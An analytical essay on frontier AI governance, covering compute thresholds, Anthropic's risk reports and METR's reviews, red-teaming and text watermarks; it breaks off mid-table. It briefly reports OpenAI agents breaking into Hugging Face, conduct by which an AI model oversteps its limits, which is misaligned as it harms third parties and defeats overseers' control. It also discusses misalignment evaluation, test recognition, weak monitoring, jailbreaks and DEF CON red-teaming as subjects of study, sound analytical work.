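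California's law sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a "frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish its plan for catastrophic risks. A legislative analysis by the California Assembly describes these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires each company to explain how it manages these risks but sets no particular standard for doing so.

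New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws, which cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

### The argument in 2024

Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of these policies included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. No model in use at the time met the American threshold, so the order addressed only dangers its drafters expected from later models. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more memorized private data, but researchers had found these effects in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

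Hooker also argued that small models were catching up. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The legal thresholds are set in operations rather than parameters, and the gap in operations was smaller because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the standard estimate, Llama took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon. A model that does better with a fifth of the compute is still a problem for a fixed threshold. Hooker attributed such gains to better data and training methods, and expected more of them.

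Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would rank models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A serious drawback of an adjusting threshold is that a company could not tell before training whether the law would cover its model, because coverage would depend on what its competitors released.

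Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the results should determine which safety measures the developer needs. EU law already takes this approach to online platforms. Any platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks, whether or not it has caused harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise presents thresholds as a way to preselect models for closer attention. Testing a model's capabilities would be a more direct trigger, but the tests come too late to govern how a developer trains it.

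The defence of thresholds as a first filter works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers only have to do some tests and paperwork, but badly for dangerous models below it, which get no further scrutiny. A threshold meant as a filter should therefore be low, even if it produces many false alarms. In 2024 even Heim and Koessler thought the American threshold probably covered no existing model, although they saw a case for concentrating on models more powerful than any yet built.

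### The evidence since then

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post noted that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

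Large AI developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs. The company benefits from looking efficient, especially since it sold shares to the public in November, as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported. But it has also argued against its immediate interest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June the company had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, which would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

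McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If McCandlish is right, this is the clearest example so far of a threshold missing a model that did real damage, though the claim is hard to confirm without OpenAI's own figures.

Hooker's prediction about efficiency has held up well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and co-authors estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, a developer will need only a thirty-sixth as many in two years:

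$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$$

The result is well below even the European threshold. At the same rate, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about 15 months of progress. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for some dangerous skills may fall more slowly, but even a much slower decline would undermine a fixed threshold within a few years.

The connection between loss and capability has also weakened. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings also varied, so small differences mean little. The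 overall pattern still suggests that reinforcement learning can add a good deal of capability that pretraining figures do not reflect. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is therefore outdated, and California was right to include compute from later training.

A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could then perform as well as one above it, although the gains level off until researchers find better ways to use the extra time. Regulators could hardly count this extra compute in advance, since it depends on how people use the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises a similar problem with distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of a stronger one and so needs much less compute of its own.

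Compute is still relevant. Kaplan describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a very small training run is still good evidence that a model is far from the frontier. Heim and Koessler were right that a compute threshold can rule out most models with little effort. But they expected the proxy to weaken gradually, and within about two years the 10^26 threshold was too high to cover all frontier models.

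### How a law can correct its own number

The AI Act provides three ways to correct for the limits of its training-compute threshold. First, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer can present evidence that it does not. Second, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. Third, the Commission can change the threshold to keep up with technical developments, and the Act specifically mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so.

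The first of these helps with harmless models above the threshold, and the second with dangerous models below it. It is unclear how much the Commission has used any of the three. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026, and the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Designation also takes much more work than counting operations, because officials have to notice the model and build a case.

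California's law has no equivalent of designation. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. A California Assembly analysis (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes meant to satisfy opponents.

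The Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommended updates every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, so the department may find it easier to change the number than to replace compute with another measure.

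California has also recommended a larger change, with baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, November 18, 2026). If the Legislature adopted these standards, the choice of compute threshold would matter less.

How a compute threshold should change depends on its purpose. To keep covering models with a certain level of capability, it should fall as algorithms improve, but to keep covering only the largest training runs, it should rise as those runs grow. The table starts both policies at 10^26 and assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and that the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave for the period since 2010.

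| Purpose of the line | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Cover the largest training runs | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two lines differ by a factor of more than 500. The AI Act leans toward the second purpose, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one. The choice between the two purposes depends partly on how quickly society learns to defend itself against older models, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

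### Who gains and who loses

A high threshold can let developers that train efficiently escape duties that fall on competitors with equally capable models. Critics have argued that this rewards the wrong behavior. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small, because companies already want to save money on training and the reports California requires cost little compared with a $70 million training run. The greater loss is to the public, because developers don't have to publish anything about a capable model that falls just below a high threshold.

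A low threshold gives the public more information but also covers smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If the same capability needs a thirty-sixth of the compute two years later, and the price of compute halves, training a model with that capability will cost about $1 million. A threshold lowered to keep covering that capability would soon apply to start-ups and some university laboratories, which have fewer lawyers and safety staff than Google or OpenAI.

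Regulators would also have more models to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 165. Their central estimate for 10^26 was 81, which may be too high if public estimates overstate compute, as Kaplan says they do for Claude. Even so, the Commission's 36 evaluators could not examine 165 models closely, and a long list might distract them from the few that matter most.

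California's revenue test eases this conflict by letting the state lower the compute line without putting the heaviest duties on small companies. Legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million during debate on the bill, so companies between the two now have lighter duties even if their models cross the compute line. However, a small company that builds a dangerous model would also avoid the heaviest duties. Anthropic's proposal to lower the line to 10^25 has the same drawback, because it applies only to large developers.

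## Safety tests and risk reports for the most capable models

A compute threshold can only identify which models deserve closer scrutiny. For the most capable models, that scrutiny usually consists of tests for dangerous abilities, followed by a report in which the developer argues that the remaining risk is low. Critics say the tests examine too little and that companies are assessing their own models. Defenders answer that outsiders can check a written argument. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of Anthropic's latest report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm.

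### From test results to "low risk"

The developer starts by naming a danger specific enough to test, such as "helps an amateur make a biological weapon" rather than "harms society." It then designs tests of the steps toward that danger. For example, it might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, and compare how many in each group can plan a laboratory procedure. It sets a threshold, a level of performance that calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. Finally, it writes a report covering the test results, the evidence about its safeguards, and how much risk remains.

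Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers succeed at a task using the internet, and 36 of another 100 succeed using the model. The test gives a rough estimate, because the groups are small, of a six-percentage-point difference, but it cannot establish whether that difference is too large. The developer usually decides that and can revise that decision later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

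The same report also covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. No single test measures this, so Anthropic built its case from eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four narrower arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the training these models received, and tests of their behavior. By its own account, each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

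Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned. A sound model passes every check, and a misaligned one passes each check a third of the time. If the model passes three independent checks, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1 percent:

$$\frac{0.2 \times (1/3)^3}{0.2 \times (1/3)^3 + 0.8} \approx 0.009$$

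If all three checks have the same blind spot, a misaligned model that passes one will pass the others too, so the second and third checks add nothing and the chance is still about 8 percent. Anthropic acknowledges some possible blind spots among its report's limitations: models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

### What a clean result can rule out

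Statisticians use the "rule of three" to interpret a test that finds no failures. Suppose a tester makes 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is then given by

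$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials, the model could still fail up to about 1 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10 percent | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
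| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a developer that wants to promise no more than one failure per million requests needs about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300.

More trials will not help if they differ from real use. A tester can sample ordinary customers' requests, but an attacker keeps trying until a request works and can then reuse it. The average failure rate matters much less to an attacker than whether any weakness exists. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

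### The limits of red-teaming

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at the DEF CON security conference tried to find vulnerabilities in eight language models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief for Data & Society, describes the event. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. That challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, and over 1,000 succeeded. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as real vulnerabilities.

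That half is not a failure rate, because people chose which attempts to submit. The exercise did show that the weaknesses existed and that amateurs could find them in under an hour. However, the organizers set the challenges in advance, so participants could not discover kinds of failure that the organizers had not thought of.

Friedler and her co-authors conclude that red-teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, such as a leaked card number. People disagree about what makes an answer "unfair", and more testers would only produce more arguments about it. They also want outsiders to have full access to the system and the company to have the money and staff to fix what the testers find. They warn against treating red-teaming as a seal of approval. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red-teaming as a cure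 for every risk verges on "security theater".

These are objections to relying on red-teaming alone, which few serious developers would now say they do. The point about access has held up better. *AI Red-Teaming is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?* (2024) notes that regulators rely on red-teaming although the public knows very little about how companies do it.

### Whether a model can be safe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, for most kinds of misuse, examining a model alone cannot show whether it is safe. A phishing email, for example, may say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to open a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model cannot refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

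They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology. Disinformation doesn't require false statements, so a model that only told the truth could still write it. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses outside the model, such as email filters and the monitoring of accounts. They say testers should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with the internet and older tools. Testers should also look for early warnings of new abilities rather than ask whether somebody can misuse a model, because the answer to that is always yes. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking may have no way to fix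 the problem and would have to admit to releasing it anyway.

They allow exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of the argument but objects to a general rule because some protections work best in the model and others around it.

The essay is mainly about people misusing a model, and it is still persuasive on that subject. It applies less well to AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no customer had disguised a harmful request as a harmless one. The agents' tendencies mattered, as did the controls meant to contain them, and a regulator would want to test both.

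### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic published a trial risk report in October 2025, alongside a review of it by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study it ran, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

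In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The rule of three also applies to surveys. If ten randomly chosen researchers all say that a model cannot do their job, as many as a quarter of all researchers might disagree.

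METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic prepared to its report.

The next report, in August, was less reassuring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Its best tests of automated research had become too easy. When a model passes nearly all of a test, the test can no longer show that the model is below a dangerous level, so the developer has to rely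 more on judgment.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests for the review. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

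Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

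How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. A bank with little money in its vault is unlikely to suffer a large robbery even if the lock is bad, but it needs a better lock as deposits grow. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because they could not do enough damage, the argument for their safety weakens with each more capable model.

Another METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), gives some reason to think this is already happening. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

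The internal version of the August report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating stayed the same because METR had not relied much on the monitoring. But a careful outsider who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

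### False precision or accountability

The objection about false precision does not fit Anthropic's overall rating well, because the rating is a word, "low", rather than a number. Anthropic was overconfident in the supporting argument, where it drew firm conclusions from a miscounted survey and tests of doubtful sensitivity. METR could identify these weaknesses because Anthropic had written the argument down and let METR read the full version. On the whole, the episode supports the defenders of measurement more than their critics.

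This accountability is weak, though, because METR cannot make Anthropic do anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. METR's reviews are too critical to come from a captive auditor, but a company that disliked them could choose a more lenient reviewer next time.

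Anthropic also controls what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since publishing a company's research methods could speed up the race that the assessment is supposed to monitor. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still have to trust its judgment of that evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

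### Government decisions without a published test

The US government has the power that METR lacks, but it has published much less of its reasoning. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The government could then access the model for up to 30 days before its release.

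The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that it nevertheless creates a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a licensing system would need. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that the president could not have required licenses anyway without support from a statute, and the order cites none.

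Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that export law fits the case.

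The models returned on July 1, but without a published standard, outsiders could not judge whether they were any safer than before. While they were unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small number of users vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

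Officials finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Conner lists basic questions that were still open in mid-October, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether a company may also share a model with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's website. The two sides agreed in September on which documents the group was seeking.

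On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the refusal covered 30 records totaling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" were and what legal authority it rested on.

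There are good reasons to keep part of such a system secret. A published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it, and might help attackers too. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the pass mark, as driving examiners can, along with the rules on which models are covered, who decides and how a company can appeal. Speed is a better argument for discretion, because officials who learn of a serious weakness in a model already on sale may have to act before anyone has designed a good test for it. That could justify an emergency order in June, but it would not justify leaving the framework unpublished in November.

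The June withdrawal is a good example of the defenders' point that an unstated judgment is harder to contest than a stated measure.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed combining the two kinds of power. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on each leading AI company to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. He said Anthropic would do so whatever its competitors did, and cited the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his broader call to slow down.

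In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would make much of this compulsory for the leading developers. They would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

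David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already writes 186-page risk reports would lose little if they became mandatory, while a newer competitor would have to hire people to write them. A waiting period for everyone may also help the leading company stay ahead.

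An earlier draft bill gives the critics somewhat better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked proposal that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought the proposal would also have made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its record and pointed to its support for California's SB 53.

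The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Limiting the duties to the leading developers would also spare most small companies. Keeping the rules secret does not protect against capture, because the public cannot see whether a company has influenced an unpublished framework.

Whether the plan would lead to capture depends mostly on who chooses the evaluators and who decides how much risk is acceptable. The comparison with banks shows a weakness in Anthropic's voluntary version, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their findings.

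## Watermarks in AI-generated text

The European Union's marking rule applies much more broadly than risk reports, which cover a handful of the most powerful models. Since August 2, 2026, almost any company that launches a text generator in the EU has had to mark its output in a way that software can detect. For ordinary prose, companies do this with a watermark, a hidden signal that a matching detector can find. Researchers had warned that no existing watermark could do everything the law describes. The law still led Anthropic to mark previously unmarked text, and many of its users objected.

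### What the law and the Code require

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Roughly, people should be able to understand a detector's result, different companies' systems should work together, the mark should survive ordinary handling, and the detector should rarely be wrong. Companies may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not apply to systems that only help with standard editing or that do not substantially change the user's input. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the rules for high-risk AI, gave systems on the market before August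 2 until December 2 to comply.

The Act does not define any of the four qualities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) adds some detail. Six independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on June 10. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey Article 50(2) either way. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

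For images, audio and video, the Code generally requires both a watermark and signed metadata, which is information attached to the file. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Companies must apply it to any text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. They must also provide free detectors, but they may restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until more reliable methods exist. By February 2, 2027, they must have a way for their detectors to work with other companies' detectors.

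The Code calls on companies to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum. Until experts agree on common benchmarks, each company uses its own to test its watermark. For now, the company also decides how many human writers a detector may wrongly flag, much as the seller of interview software can decide which risks are acceptable.

### How SynthID-Text hides a signal

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works.

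A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and it gives "overcast" and "gray" the same probability. Normally a random number would determine which one it picks, but SynthID-Text uses a secret key instead.

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that determines all the scores in the next step.
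2. From the seed, it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for each possible token in each round of a tournament. To anyone without the key, these scores look random.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A tournament with three rounds needs eight, and a likely word may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and a random choice breaks any tie. The last token left becomes the next word.

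The software's scores for "overcast" and "gray" depend on the preceding four words, so "gray" might win after four different words. With two competitors in each match, the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

To check a text, the detector uses the key and the preceding tokens to recalculate the scores, then takes their average:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

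Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ is the number of rounds, and $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$, given the seed $r_t$. Scores average about 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat more for marked text. The detector doesn't need access to the model.

### Why short texts, facts and code carry little signal

The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model has. Consider a tournament with a single round. If both candidates are the same word, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner's score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words have a score of 0, so it averages 0.75. Let $C$ be the chance of drawing the same word twice. The expected score is then

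$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-C}{4}$$

| Possible next words | Chance of drawing the same word twice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely words | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Two equally likely words | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| One word at 90 percent, another at 10 percent | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| One certain word | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Factual text often leaves only one good choice for the next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so it carries no watermark signal. Computer code has many such places, because a program may fail if one term changes. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so the signal may weaken as models improve.

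Short texts are hard to identify for a different reason. The average score of an unmarked text also varies by chance, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the length. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give an approximate formula for the number of tokens a one-round detector needs. If it should flag 1 percent of unmarked texts and catch 95 percent of marked ones, the formula is

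$$n \approx \frac{(2.33 + 1.64)^2}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the average score of marked text exceeds 0.5. If marked text averages 0.55, the detector needs about 1,600 tokens. If it averages 0.525, the detector needs about 6,300, because halving the signal quadruples the required length. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per token, although each additional round adds less than the one before.

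### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that all new Claude models would watermark their text, with no way for users to turn it off. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) examined the arguments that followed in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Users said that the watermark made the writing worse, especially code, and that it secretly identified them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others complained that it was impossible to remove. The business press reported that users were canceling their subscriptions. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

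Anthropic answered with an analogy in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). If people play Monopoly using the digits of pi instead of dice, the game is just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could later check the list of moves and recognize the source. Anthropic also said that its internal tests had found no effect on quality, and that the mark contained no hidden characters and no information about the user.

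Anthropic was fairly open about the watermark's limits. A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a person's own writing may carry the mark after Claude has only proofread or translated it. Anthropic also acknowledged that a thorough rewrite can remove the mark.

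Outsiders could check only some of these claims. Anyone can search Claude's text for hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic's account of them was correct. To settle the argument over quality, Anthropic would have to release matching answers with and without the watermark. The privacy claim is the hardest to check. A company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify a text's author by finding which key fits. The published method doesn't do this, but nobody could tell from the text alone whether a company had changed it. An independent auditor would have to inspect how the company manages its keys, and no such auditor exists.

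### A test on two open models

Because no outsider could turn off Claude's watermark, Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 prompts three times. The first answer was watermarked. The second was unmarked but began from the same random starting point, and the third was unmarked and began from a different one, which showed how much answers vary by chance. The models also attempted 364 programming problems ten times each.

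The watermark had almost no effect on prose. Marked answers were about as predictable to another language model as unmarked ones, and a third model, used to pick the better answer, chose each kind about equally often. On the programming problems, Gemma's success rate was 61.8 percent with the watermark and 61.4 percent without it. Llama's fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent with the watermark, a small but probably real drop. An earlier study of nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no significant difference in user ratings, though Google ran that study itself. The users' fears about quality therefore look mostly unfounded for this method.

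Detection was much less impressive. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found 39 percent of marked texts at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 percent at 400. On code it was close to guessing, since given one marked and one unmarked program, it would score the marked one higher about 55 to 57 percent of the time. No detector could have done well, because at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

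These figures measure the published method, not any company's deployed system. Nemecek and colleagues used English prompts and a detector that averages the scores, but Google has also released a more sophisticated detector. Anthropic might use stronger settings, but its models are much more capable than the two tested, which may leave fewer choices for the watermark to influence.

The Commission's July guidelines treat source code as a technical output that Article 50(2) does not cover, according to the law firm William Fry, although a separate explanation of the code in ordinary language is still covered. Nemecek and colleagues say the duty to make content detectable covers code as well as prose. On their reading, the weak result on code might suggest that companies are breaking the law, but under the guidelines it would not. The weakness therefore matters more for short prose that the law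 does cover, such as product reviews, emails and homework answers.

### Right and wrong flags

The chance that a flagged text is actually watermarked depends on how common watermarked texts are. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short essays of 200 tokens each, some watermarked and the rest written by students themselves. The table uses the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured.

| | 20 percent marked | 2 percent marked |
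|---|---|---|
| Marked essays | 200 | 20 |
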